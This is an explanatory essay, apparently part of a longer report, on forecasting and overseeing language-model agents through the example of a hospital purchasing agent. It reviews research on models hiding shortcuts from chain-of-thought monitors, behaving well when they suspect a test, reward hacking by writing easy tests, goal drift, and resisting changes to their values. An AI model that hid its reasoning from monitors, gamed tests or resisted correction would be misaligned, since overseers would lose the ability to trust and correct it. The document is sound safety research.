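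The article *Vingean uncertainty* explains why a much stronger player's moves are unpredictable. Anyone who could always predict the next move of the chess computer Deep Blue could play as well as Deep Blue by making that move. The article also describes RandomBlue, a hypothetical program that picks each move at random using your own probabilities for what Deep Blue would do. Your forecast for any single move is the same for both programs, but you expect Deep Blue to win and RandomBlue to lose. This is because a surprising move from Deep Blue is probably better than the one you found, while a surprising move from RandomBlue is probably a blunder.

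This kind of forecast doesn't require an intelligent system. One reader of Yudkowsky's essay gave the example of a thermostat set to 20°C, which makes the room's temperature predictable although nobody knows when the heating will come on. The forecast depends on the system correcting deviations from its target. A purchasing agent that checks the storeroom and reorders when a delivery is late does this to some extent, whether or not it maximises anything.

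Even with a strong maximiser, knowing the goal lets people predict only some of its behaviour. If the hospital's agent minimised spending, managers could predict low spending, but not whether the agent would achieve it by bargaining, ordering too few gloves or inventing a delivery record. They would also need to know the goal precisely, since valuing an on-time delivery at 200 instead of 100 is enough to move the order from B to A.

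### Familiar and unfamiliar situations

If the agent decides by asking what a buyer does in such a situation, a forecaster can ask the same question. An experienced buyer could probably guess most of the agent's routine orders without knowing any probabilities or utilities, because the buyer and the agent have learned much the same customs.

Predicting an agent that reasons in natural language should become harder when no custom applies or customs conflict. Suppose supplier A's AI agent offers the hospital's agent a discount for recommending A to other hospitals. The hospital's agent could treat the offer as an ordinary discount, a request for a reference or a bribe. Each reading leads to a different action, and small details of wording might determine which reading it adopts. The novelty of the offer wouldn't in itself make a maximiser harder to predict, since the forecaster could still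 ask which response best serves its goal. But the forecaster would have to work out the consequences of each response, which is also hard in a new situation.

### Splitting error into bias and variance

The best-known study of how much models' failures vary is by Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*. They asked models the same questions many times and split the error on each question into two parts:

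error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one. Variance measures how widely the separate answers scatter around that average. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance, added up over all questions:

error-incoherence = Σ variance / Σ error

A value of 0 means the model makes the same mistakes every time, while a value near 1 means nearly all of its error comes from differences between attempts.

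The formula is simplest for a software test that the model's code either passes or fails. If the code passes in a share p of runs, the error is 1 − p, bias² is (1 − p)² and the variance is p(1 − p). Suppose two agents each face five tests and pass 80% of them on average. The first always fails the same test and always passes the other four, so its error-incoherence is 0. The second passes each test in 80% of runs, so its error-incoherence is 0.8. The agents are equally accurate, but only for the first can we predict which test it will fail.

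Hägele and colleagues asked whether future AI failures will come from the steady pursuit of a wrong goal, which would appear as bias, or from inconsistent behaviour. In a blog post, they compare failures from inconsistency to industrial accidents, using the hypothetical example of an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down.

The models tested were Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all from 2025. The tasks were multiple-choice questions on graduate-level science and general knowledge, repairs to real software, and questions about safety-related attitudes, such as how the model felt about being disconnected. Each model answered each question at least 30 times. For the science and general-knowledge questions, the prompt usually contained one of 10 different sets of worked examples, and the model answered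 three times with each set. The variance therefore reflects changes in the examples as well as random sampling.

### Longer reasoning and more varied failures

Hägele and colleagues sorted questions by how long a model reasoned about them on average, and found that error-incoherence rose with reasoning length in every setting. On the software tasks, it rose with the number of actions the agent took.

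Models reason longer about harder questions, so difficulty could explain this result. To control for it, Hägele and colleagues split the attempts at each question at the median reasoning length. The longer attempts had substantially higher error-incoherence, although the two groups were about equally accurate. Splitting attempts at the software tasks by number of actions gave a similar result.

Giving models a larger reasoning budget, by contrast, raised accuracy and slightly lowered error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4. Averaging over attempts also lowered error-incoherence. When Hägele and colleagues averaged o4-mini's answers to science questions over groups of up to 32 attempts, the variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, while the bias stayed the same. For example, if bias² is 1 and the variance is 9, averaging nine attempts cuts the variance to 1 and error-incoherence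 from 0.9 to 0.5. The purchasing agent could combine several attempts before it places an order, but doing so afterwards would not undo the order.

Larger Qwen3 models had lower error-incoherence on easy questions and somewhat higher on the hardest ones, though the increase was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained networks of at most 5 million parameters to imitate an optimiser one step at a time. Making these networks larger reduced their bias faster than their variance.

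### The dispute over the measure

Critics objected that the measure has little to do with what most people mean by incoherence. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 is almost perfectly "incoherent", yet it is hardly ever wrong. The pass-or-fail formula has the same problem. Error-incoherence for a single test equals the pass rate p, so code that passes in 99.9% of runs scores 0.999. Critics said a rock would count as perfectly coherent, as would a broken model that always gives the same wrong answer.

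One of the study's co-authors accepted the point about the broken model, but replied that a rock has no score until someone specifies what it is supposed to do. The co-authors also conceded that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and that their blog post had overstated some implications. They revised the post to clarify that the measure describes what a model's errors are like, not how often it makes them. They still consider the link with longer reasoning robust.

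The cause of that link is still unknown. Critics suggested that a long argument can make more answers to a question look plausible than a short one can, which would be a property of the question rather than the model. A model may also reason longer because it is already undecided between answers. The reasoning-budget result is some evidence for this, since deliberately making models reason longer did not make their failures more varied.

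Hägele and colleagues suggest, without testing any mechanism, that variance builds up over a long run unless something corrects it. A simple model shows that this can't be the whole explanation. Suppose each step adds an independent error with mean m and variance s². After n steps, bias² is n²m² and variance is ns², so bias² grows faster. With m at 0.1 and s² at 1, error-incoherence falls from 0.99 after one step to 0.5 after 100. For it to rise, something else has to happen, such as early differences growing as the run continues. For example, an agent that happens to start its reasoning with "price" instead of "punctuality" may reach quite a different decision.

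The varied failures in the study are weak evidence against a capable agent steadily pursuing a bad goal, since such an agent would be expected to fail in the same direction each time. A co-author made a similar point in reply to critics, saying that a deceptive agent would show up as bias. But the bias would appear only if the agent acted on its goal during the test. An agent that behaved well whenever it suspected it was being tested could get any score. Varied behaviour is also not always confused, since the best strategy in a game such as poker is partly random. And a failure that occurs in only some runs can still follow a regular pattern once it starts, as the steadily rising consumption in *BioBlue* did.

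### Equal scores and unequal danger

Error-incoherence is a ratio, so it doesn't depend on how large the errors are. Suppose the hospital wants 100 boxes of gloves in the storeroom every Monday and has to cancel operations if there are fewer than 50. Two purchasing agents produce the following results:

| | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| Boxes in half of the weeks | 96 | 20 |
| Boxes in the other half | 102 | 140 |
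| Average | 99 | 80 |
| Bias² | 1 | 400 |
| Variance | 9 | 3,600 |
| Error-incoherence | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Weeks with cancelled operations | None | Half |

Both agents have an error-incoherence of 0.9, but the first is harmless and the second closes the theatres every other week.

Even the total error can hide the danger when a few failures are much worse than the rest. According to *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), AI agents commonly have this pattern, with mostly benign failures and some catastrophic ones. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) therefore leave safety out of the overall reliability score in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, because an agent that acts safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% would still have an excellent average.

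Rabanser and colleagues use the formula (2p − 1)² to measure how repeatable an agent's success on a task is, where p is the share of runs that succeed. An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, one that succeeds in 90% of runs scores 0.64, and one that succeeds in half scores 0. They separately measure whether the agent takes similar actions in a similar order each time, which matters to an auditor even if every run succeeds. They tested 15 models released over 24 months on two benchmarks and found that overall reliability, which also covers robustness and well-judged confidence, had improved much less than accuracy.

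### Forecasting the next action

Some decisions can be predicted well from the prompt. Esakkiraja and colleagues' probes could usually predict, before any reasoning, whether a model would call a tool. *Where Do CoT Training Gains Land in LLM based Agents?* (2026) found that training agents on chains of thought made their actions easier to predict directly from the prompt and harder to change by inserting reasoning for a different action. Such training may therefore make an agent's next action more predictable and its written reasoning less important to the choice.

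When the prompt doesn't settle the choice, an agent's action becomes easier to predict as its reasoning goes on. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, studied gpt-oss-20b in a small maze where it had to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. They interrupted its reasoning at many points and made it choose one of four directions. In the first tenth of the reasoning, it gave an average probability of 35% to the direction it eventually took, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. In the final quarter, that probability was 92%.

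The model's preferred direction changed six times on average before settling, typically about halfway through its reasoning. When the text included an explicit decision, it usually appeared about 500 tokens after the preference had settled. Someone who can interrupt the model and force an answer can therefore predict its action considerably earlier than someone who waits for a decision to appear in the text.

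Okcu and colleagues also tested how well a goal predicts individual actions. They fitted a function that gives each position in the maze a value, based on the model's internal activity and its moves, and assumed that the model tends to move towards higher values. On cases not used in the fitting, the function predicted 29% of moves from activity before the reasoning and 45% from activity after it. These are poor results for a choice among four directions, although a different kind of value function might do better. In three examples, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its way and still chose to walk into it, which no one could have predicted from its goal and beliefs.

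Another approach is to train a separate model to make the forecast. In *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task*, Levy, Goldberg and Stickland (2026) started with a copy of the model they wanted to predict. They trained it to read one chain of thought and estimate how likely the original model was to give the same answer again. For Qwen3.5-2B, these forecasts had a rank correlation of 0.74 with how often the answer recurred in repeated runs, where 1 is a perfect ordering and 0 is no relationship. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, reading the same chains without this training, reached only 0.22 and 0.27.

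So a chain of thought can contain information about an agent's future behaviour that even a capable reader misses. But the forecasters did not transfer well to new kinds of problem. For another model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, forecasters trained on two kinds of problem reached correlations of only 0.005 to 0.24 on a third, until Levy and colleagues trained them on that kind too. A forecaster trained on glove orders might therefore be of little use when the agent first has to negotiate a contract.

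### Asking the model, or asking people

An easier way to predict an agent's behaviour would be to ask it what it would do. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested this with 12 models, including versions of Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5, on nine evaluations of behaviour such as lying under pressure, breaking company policy and giving up a correct answer when a user objects. For each model, they compared forecasts of which situations would produce each behaviour most often.

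| Basis of the forecast | Average correlation with behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model's report about itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model's report about itself, after seeing the exact test items | 0.24 |
| The model's report about capable AI agents in general, with the same items | 0.28 |
| Other models' reports about themselves, with the same items | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

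The models' predictions captured something about how AI systems behave, but very little about how each model differed from the others. The predictions were also too favourable to the model making them. On evaluations of harmful behaviour, a model's estimate from a description was 15 percentage points lower for itself than for AI agents in general. Larger models were not clearly better than smaller ones at predicting their own behaviour, though the data can't rule out a small improvement.

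The average in the last row of the table fits the view that models have learned similar responses to similar situations, but the correlations varied widely between evaluations. Other models' behaviour predicted cheating on tests of reward hacking with a correlation of 0.89. The correlation was −0.09 on one of the two evaluations of agents following company policy, which is closer to the purchasing agent's work.

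There is less evidence about how well people can forecast a model's behaviour. Researchers use "simulatability" to mean someone's ability to correctly predict a model's outputs after seeing its explanations. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) notes that early evaluations used controlled studies with people, which are hard to scale. It also cites work showing that models' explanations of their own answers don't consistently match what they do when the input changes. Using a language model in place of the human forecaster is cheaper, but the model can predict the answer without relying on the explanation, in which case its success doesn't show that the explanation would help a person.

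### What can be forecast at present

For a routine glove order, the hospital can probably forecast the agent's next action from the prompt and a record of similar orders. When the prompt leaves the choice open, the hospital may not be able to forecast the action confidently until the agent is well into its reasoning. The hospital can forecast the outcome most safely when the agent gets regular feedback, such as a daily stock check, and can correct its mistakes.

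The most dependable way to forecast how often the agent does something is to run it many times in the conditions it will face. This works well for common behaviour, but rare acts take many more runs to detect. If the agent pays a fraudulent invoice in 1% of cases, 30 test runs will miss the problem 74% of the time, and the hospital needs about 300 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it once. For an act with a probability of 1 in 10,000, it needs about 30,000. Even that many runs provide little evidence about situations the tests don't include, such as the first time another company's AI agent offers a discount in return for a recommendation.

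## Whether reading the deliberation helps to oversee the agent

The first time another company's AI agent offers the hospital's purchasing agent a discount in return for a recommendation, records of past orders won't help a manager much to predict the response. But the purchasing agent writes out its reasoning before it acts, so the manager could read its thoughts on the offer and stop it before it accepts. How much the manager learns depends on how closely the written reasoning is connected to the decision.

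### Goals in plain language

The philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argued in *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe* (2023) that language agents are easier to keep under control than earlier designs, because people give them goals in ordinary language and can read their stored goals and plans. The philosophers expect this to help with three known difficulties.

Systems that learn their goals from a reward have three problems. The first is reward misspecification, where the reward leaves out something the designers care about. For example, a system rewarded only for low spending might learn to leave the storeroom empty. The second is goal misgeneralisation, where a system learns a goal that fitted its training but isn't the intended one. If the cheapest supplier was always the most punctual during training, the system might have learned to value either low prices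 or punctuality. The third is uninterpretability, since nobody can read a goal directly from a network's parameters. The hospital's agent instead gets its goal as a written sentence about keeping the theatres supplied at a reasonable price. A manager can open the file and rewrite the sentence, and the model has been trained on enough human writing to interpret it as ruling out an empty storeroom.

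Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini add that people can predict such an agent by folk psychology, the everyday habit of explaining actions by beliefs and desires. They note that the agent doesn't need to have real beliefs for this, only to behave as though it did. Such predictions mostly work, though Okcu and colleagues' model sometimes reported a wall and then chose to walk into it.

A commenter on the forum version of the essay asked whether such agents would be too slow to compete with other designs, and what would protect the underlying model from attack. The philosopher Yum objected that an agent that is easy to instruct is also easy for malicious people to instruct. Kirk-Giannini replied that the original claim was only about catastrophes in which people lose control of an AI system, which limits the claim but does not answer Yum's objection.

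Changes in training since 2023 are a bigger problem for the argument, which works best for a model that learned mainly by imitating people. When developers also train the model on outcomes, a badly chosen reward can affect how it interprets the sentence in the file that states its goal. The manager can still read that sentence but can't tell from it how the model has learned to act on it.

### Approving steps instead of results

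Readable steps also let an overseer judge the work step by step. In process supervision, training rewards each step that an overseer considers sound, while outcome supervision rewards only the final result. Suppose the agent makes two mistakes in a budget that cancel out. Outcome supervision rewards the whole calculation, mistakes included, whereas process supervision penalises the two faulty lines and so shows the agent where it went wrong. Process supervision takes more work, because someone has to judge every line.

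Judging single steps doesn't stop an agent from learning a bad plan spread over several of them. Reinforcement learning normally gives a step credit for rewards that arrive later. If rₜ is the reward at step t, the credit for that step is

rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

where γ, a number between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose cutting off everything after the first term and adding an overseer's approval aₜ, so that the credit becomes

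rₜ + aₜ

MONA (myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval) trains an agent to optimise only one step ahead. The overseer supplies the foresight by rating how useful each step seems for the whole task.

Suppose the purchasing agent first writes a checklist for acceptable deliveries, and later earns a reward if its order passes. A lax checklist makes the reward easy to earn.

| Checklist | Manager's approval | Later reward, on average | Ordinary credit (γ = 1) | MONA's credit |
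|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| Lax | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

Ordinary training favours the lax checklist even though it takes the manager's approval into account. MONA favours the strict one, even if the manager hasn't noticed that a lax checklist would lead to higher reward later.

In one of Farquhar and colleagues' experiments, a language model wrote tests for a program, then wrote the program, and earned a reward if the program passed. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught it to write easy tests that a wrong program could pass. MONA prevented this, as well as the multi-step tricks that ordinary training produced in two other settings.

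The drawback is that the agent can't learn a good plan if the overseer doesn't see its value. If the manager sees no point in renting an extra shelf, the agent won't learn to rent one, however much early deliveries from supplier B would save. MONA also doesn't protect against a single step that fools the overseer by itself.

Approving an agent's lines of reasoning teaches the model which thoughts look good when written down, which is a problem for anyone who also wants to read that reasoning. The problem doesn't arise in the same way when the approved steps are pieces of work, such as a checklist or a test, because the overseer is then shaping the work.

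### One sentence, four readings

Suppose the agent writes that B is late one time in five and that the hospital has to cancel operations when this happens, and then orders from A. The four views of verbal deciding give a manager different reasons to care about what the agent wrote.

| View | What the text is | What the manager can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern completion | A record of the norms the agent applied | Check whether it has understood the situation and its role |
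| Search | A record of options tried and rejected | Correct a wrong fact and expect the choice to respond |
| Choice first | A justification | Learn which reasons the model finds presentable |
| Good-enough choosing | A partial record of a short comparison | Look for suppliers that the agent never considered |

On the search view, if B has recently become more punctual, correcting its delivery rate should help. The correction would have no effect if the network had settled on A before it wrote anything. On the pattern-completion view, the agent's earlier description of the situation is probably more revealing. If the agent classes a discount offered in exchange for a recommendation as an "ordinary discount", it makes its mistake there, and the rest of its reasoning may follow sensibly.

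A different problem arises when the agent settles for a good-enough option, because its text could be entirely accurate and still leave out the cheaper supplier C. However carefully the manager read the text, they would have to know the market to notice the omission.

### What a reader gains

Reading the reasoning helps at present. In *Monitoring Monitorability*, Guan, Wang and colleagues found that, in practical settings, readers that saw a model's chain of thought were better at detection than readers that saw only its actions. In three kinds of test, readers had to tell whether a change the experimenters made to the model's input affected its answer, how the model reached its answer, or whether the output had some property, such as relying on a forbidden shortcut. The leading models of the time were mostly but not perfectly readable on these tests, and longer chains typically revealed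 more.

Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, give two reasons why a chain of thought might reveal what a model intends. The model may need the text because the task takes more sequential steps than it can do in one pass. Or it may tend to write its thoughts down even when it doesn't need to. The first reason is much more robust, because a change in training could remove a habit without making the model less capable. They therefore call this opportunity for oversight fragile and ask developers to consider how their decisions affect it.

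Reasoning can also mislead by leaving out a cause. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) documented models using hints without mentioning them in their reasoning. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) reports a simulation in which a model reviewing another model's work missed 19% of violations when it saw only the actions and 51% when it also saw the full reasoning. Nobody has published an explanation, but a fluent excuse may persuade a model much as it persuades a person.

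### Reasoning that never reaches the page

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) studies how well a model can solve problems without writing anything down and how well it can control what its written reasoning contains. Either ability could make the written reasoning less useful for oversight.

The first ability improves with pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict ordinary text. Developers measure progress at this stage by perplexity:

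perplexity = exp(average surprise)

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A model that gives every correct next token a probability of one eighth has a perplexity of 8. OpenAI found that models with lower perplexity reason better without a chain of thought, plausibly because human writing leaves out most of the working. If an invoice lists 12 boxes at 35 each and the next number is the total, a network that predicts 420 has done the multiplication without writing it out, so getting better at predicting invoices partly means getting better at doing arithmetic without writing out the steps.

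In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects further evidence of a strong correlation between models' perplexity and the length of task they can manage without written reasoning, and asks all the leading developers to publish this relationship for their own models. Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem* describes a recent architectural change at OpenAI that lets models think for longer before each written token, which probably makes them more capable and leaves less of their reasoning to read.

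The second ability can grow with reinforcement learning and with training on other models' text. OpenAI reasonably calls both measures imperfect proxies, because a model that can work silently or control its reasoning may not do so. It still concludes that models will become harder to oversee through their written reasoning as they become more intelligent. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) tested frontier models for the UK's AI Security Institute and similarly found that many of the properties that oversight depends on are weakening.

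### When training rewards the right words

A developer that sees a model planning a shortcut in its reasoning may want to penalise the plan. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives an example of what can follow, which Cheng (2026) picked out in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. Google analysed a small training run, not part of any production model, in which training put direct pressure on the written reasoning. Words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent over the run, so anyone counting them would have thought the model was taking fewer shortcuts.

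Meanwhile, features associated with shortcuts became 26% more common in the model's solutions, and the share of shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start, 11 of them unmentioned, there were 126 at the end, 46 of them unmentioned. In a comparable run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that direct pressure on the text caused the drop in mentions. Two small runs can't show how large the effect would be in a full-sized model.

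For this reason, Google avoids using the verdicts of its automatic readers as a training signal, thezvi reports in *Gemini 4 Argon*. This may not be enough, because penalising only a model's final output can also change its reasoning, according to *Research note optimizing the final output can obfuscate CoT*, which distinguishes two ways this could happen. First, the same parameters produce both texts, so a model that learns to avoid a topic in its output may also avoid it in its reasoning. Second, the output depends on the reasoning before it, so training can reinforce reasoning that leads to an acceptable output. A proposed remedy is to have one model write the reasoning and another the output, and to reward the first only for completing the task.

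Training can also make reasoning more revealing. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) reward a model when its chain of thought is informative about its output. They measure this by mutual information, which is how much reading the chain reduces uncertainty about the output. If the purchasing agent is equally likely to order A or B, the uncertainty is 1 bit. If a reader of the chain can then predict the order with 90% confidence, about 0.47 bits remain, so reading the chain removed about 0.53 bits.

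The method helped in all three models whose reasoning had become less revealing through earlier training. In models without that damage, it made unsafe answers easier to predict from the reasoning. The reward doesn't depend on a reader's approval, so the model isn't rewarded for sounding scrupulous. However, mutual information measures only how well the reasoning predicts an order, not how well it helps a reader understand it. A chain that consisted only of "I will order from A" would supply the full bit of information without giving a reason for the order.

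### When the text is worth reading

Reading the deliberation helps most when the task requires the written steps and training hasn't rewarded those steps for how they look to a reader. The hospital can test the first condition by making the agent answer without reasoning on a sample of past cases. If it places nearly the same routine glove orders, a manager would do better to compare the orders with the delivery records than to read the reasoning. If it can no longer trace gloves through a chain of wholesalers, it depends on steps in the text, and those are worth checking for mistakes. This fits Thezvi's account of Gemini 4 Argon, in which the model can often keep a reader from learning what it is doing but then does worse on hard tasks.

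The second condition is harder to check from outside, because only the developer knows what the training rewarded. The hospital's managers can at least avoid trying several prompts and keeping the one that produces the most reassuring reasoning, since this selects for reassurance, though much more weakly than training would.

How much a clean chain of thought should reassure the manager depends on the same condition. Suppose 5% of the agent's orders involve a forbidden shortcut, and the manager notices every shortcut the agent mentions and raises no false alarms. If 11.2% of shortcuts go unmentioned, as in Google's starting figure, an order with clean reasoning has a 0.6% chance of involving one. With the final figure of 36.4%, the chance is 1.9%, about three times as high. An open admission is strong evidence in both cases, so a manager who no longer trusts clean reasoning still has some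 reason to look for admissions.

The hospital can also consider this when choosing a model. Guan and colleagues found that a smaller model that reasons at length can match a larger one that reasons briefly, and that its reasoning reveals more, though it uses more computing power overall. The extra computing power may be worthwhile for purchases that can wait an hour and that a manager intends to review.

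## Whether goals held in words stay stable

A manager who checks the purchasing agent's reasoning on Monday may want to assume that the agent will still pursue the same goal on Friday. Goal drift is an agent's gradual departure from the goal its operator assigned. The classical argument that a capable agent will protect its goal is about maximisers, and it applies only partly to an agent whose goal is a sentence.

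### Why a maximiser protects its goal

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), the AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued that almost all advanced AI systems will protect their utility functions from modification unless their designers counteract this tendency. An agent considering a change to its goal can judge the change only by its present goal. Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) gives the example of an agent that loves books. If an arsonist gave it the goal of burning them, it would destroy what it now values, so it has a reason to resist the change.

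Suppose the hospital's agent is a maximiser that values an on-time delivery at 200, and someone proposes resetting this value to 100. The agent can predict that it would then order from supplier B. By its present values, each order from B is worth 120, compared with 130 from supplier A, so it would lose 520 over 52 weekly orders. It should therefore refuse the reset, and should be willing to give up as much as 520 to prevent it. A reset to 150 would make no difference, because the agent would still order from A.

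Omohundro allows for some exceptions. A utility function could reward the agent for changing it, or take up so much storage that deleting unused parts is worthwhile. An agent could also deter an enemy by adopting a desire to retaliate even when doing so harms itself, and letting the enemy see that desire.

### A fixed sentence with a shifting meaning

The real purchasing agent's prompt includes a sentence about keeping the theatres supplied at a reasonable price. The model rereads this sentence before every action, along with everything that has happened since the previous action, so its interpretation can change even if nobody edits the sentence.

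Suppose the agent accepts any price up to 1% above what it paid the week before. Starting from 60, it could be paying about 100 a year later. It would probably have rejected a single jump from 60 to 100, but it never had to consider one. Omohundro's argument requires an agent that notices a proposed change and judges it by a goal that has stayed fixed until then, whereas this agent's standard rises with the prices it pays.

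The argument still has some force for language models, because a model can work through it in writing when someone openly proposes a change to its goals. *Technical Report* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) cites work by Greenblatt and colleagues in which models sometimes tried to prevent changes to their values without being prompted to. An agent that resists openly proposed changes could still drift through small reinterpretations it doesn't notice.

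### Goals in the context and goals in the weights

Leibo and colleagues distinguish explicit norms, which people can state as rules, from implicit norms, which guide behaviour but are hard to put into words. In their model, a newly learned explicit norm is stored in memory and affects a decision only when it enters the working text, while an implicit norm is stored in the network's weights. For the purchasing agent, the sentence about reasonable prices is an explicit norm, and a trained tendency not to reveal personal data is an implicit one.

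People can argue themselves out of an explicit norm. In one of Leibo and colleagues' examples, someone feels obliged to give money to fight poverty in a distant place, then reflects that much richer people give nothing and decides the obligation doesn't exist. Implicit norms resist good and bad arguments alike and change only through repetition. When the two kinds conflict, people tend to follow the implicit norm. Leibo and colleagues compare this to the finding that changing a model's weights produces a behaviour more robustly than prompting for it.

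Much of their evidence is about people, but part of the account is true of most language-model agents because of how those agents are built. The weights normally stay fixed while the agent runs, so nothing it reads or writes during a task can change them. The text can still affect which of the model's learned tendencies influence an action.

Goals in the prompt and goals in the weights lead to different predictions for long tasks. When the goal is in the prompt, the agent's next action depends on both the goal and a growing record of past actions. As a rough illustration, suppose the goal sentence has as much influence as 20 past actions, and the agent follows it with probability 20/(20 + n) after n actions that went against it. The probability is 80% after 5 such actions, 50% after 20 and 25% after 60. Actions that followed the goal would raise the probability, so an agent that starts well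 should become steadier, while early lapses should make further lapses more likely. A goal in the weights shouldn't weaken as the task gets longer. If it conflicts with the prompt, the agent should drift mainly towards what it learned in training.

### Drift in a trading simulation

Arike and colleagues had four models manage a simulated investment fund over sequences of more than 100,000 tokens. The system prompt, the operator's standing instructions, gave the agent the goal of either maximising profit or minimising the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. Emails and news articles then pushed it towards the other goal, though none contained a direct instruction to switch. The drift score is how much this pressure reduced the share of the budget invested in stocks that fit the assigned goal. If the share falls from 80% to 60%, the score is 0.2.

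When the prompt simply stated the goal, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 for low emissions. Drift fell sharply when the prompt called the stated goal the agent's "one and only goal" and told the agent to ignore the other goal. Messages worked best when they appealed to helpfulness, harmlessness or honesty, which developers commonly train models to value.

In a harder version, the agent pursued profit temporarily, as a step towards reducing emissions, and then had to switch back on its own. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks after the switch in 240 runs, even when the temporary phase had lasted 64 steps. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after a temporary phase of 16 steps. Agents failed to sell old holdings more often than they bought new ones that conflicted with the goal.

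Arike and colleagues then tested whether distance from the prompt caused the drift. When they replaced the temporary phase with one repeated token, the models mostly drifted much less. When they replaced the agent's earlier replies with random strings, drift grew with the number of replaced replies. This suggests that the agents were imitating their own record, as the models in *BioBlue* may have done when their consumption kept rising. Arike and colleagues call the evidence for this explanation "only suggestive", since most of the correlations behind it were not statistically significant.

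Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the simulation with newer models. In one experiment, each model had the goal of maximising profit and faced 30 steps of pressure to invest in greener companies. In another, each model took over for 10 steps from a GPT-4o mini agent that had already drifted.

| Model | Under pressure from the start | After taking over the drifted history |
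|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini | Almost no drift | Returned to the assigned goal |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, both with reasoning | Almost no drift | Usually identified the goal but struggled to pursue it |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash without reasoning, and Qwen3-235B | Almost no drift | Adopted the drift |

This is roughly what the account based on precedent predicts. An agent with a good record keeps pursuing its goal, while one that inherits a bad record often continues the bad behaviour. When the inherited history included a temporary goal lasting 32 steps, only GPT-5.1 consistently returned to the right goal within 10 steps. Most of the other models invested new money correctly but kept stocks that the earlier agent had bought. Menon and colleagues count this as drift because the prompt required the agent to use its whole budget. It could also be a failure to undo another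 agent's decisions.

The effect also depends on the setting. In a simulated emergency room, where the agent was told to prioritise insured patients but faced pressure to go by medical need, most models recovered from the inherited history. Menon and colleagues suggest that sorting a queue may be less confusing than managing a portfolio. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so current agents may well recover more often.

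### When the prompt conflicts with training

Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, tested whether agents drift towards the values they learned in training. Three coding agents each did 12 programming tasks under an instruction that favoured one value over another, such as useful data over privacy. Some runs included code comments in favour of the other value.

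When comments argued for privacy, GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 often abandoned an instruction to export personal data without anonymising it. They almost never abandoned the opposite instruction. Grok Code Fast 1 instead drifted away from privacy, and Saebo and colleagues suggest that it may have had less safety training. In a test of speed against security, GPT-5 mini was ignoring the instruction to favour speed in every run by the ninth task, while the other two models rarely ignored it.

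The direction of drift mostly fits the claim that implicit norms override explicit instructions. But some of the comments were written as if they came from security reviewers or reported a legal problem. A careful programmer who read that auditors had just objected to the exports might also stop following the old instruction. The agents may have treated the comments as new information about what their employer wanted. That would be reasonable if the comments were genuine, but it would also let anyone who can edit the code steer the agent by inventing a security concern.

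In *Constitutional adapters* (Lowet and Kurzeja, 2026), small additions to a network, trained on examples of principled behaviour, still protected a model from harmful requests after long stretches of unrelated text. The protection a system prompt gave faded over the same distance. This supports the prediction that trained principles last longer than prompted ones, at least in small models. It also shows that distance from the prompt can matter, although distance explained little of the drift in the trading simulation.

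### Reflecting on the goal itself

Some AI safety researchers worry that an agent will change its goal by thinking about it, through steps that resemble the reasoning that makes it good at its job. A capable agent often has to work out why it is doing something. The purchasing agent compares quotes to buy gloves, and buys gloves to keep the hospital's theatres supplied. If it then considers why the theatres should be supplied, it might decide that the real aim is to help patients, and conclude that another hospital needs the gloves more.

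According to the goal-preservation argument, an agent has reason to keep its goal because replacing it wouldn't help achieve it. But an agent that only vaguely understands its goal also has good reason to clarify it. Omohundro expected this too, since a system that wants its improved successors to serve its present goals must make those goals clear. Several interpretations of a model's training may agree in ordinary cases but differ in unusual ones. Once the model has settled on one, it has the same reason to defend that interpretation as it would any other goal, even if the interpretation is wrong.

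Reflection can also correct errors. An agent with a 1% chance of misreading its goal at each step, and no way to correct the mistake, has only a 37% chance of still reading it correctly after 100 steps. If it also has a 20% chance of correcting a misreading at each step, its long-run chance of reading the goal correctly is about 95%, by the same arithmetic as for self-critique. A written goal makes misreadings easier to correct because the agent can reread the original sentence.

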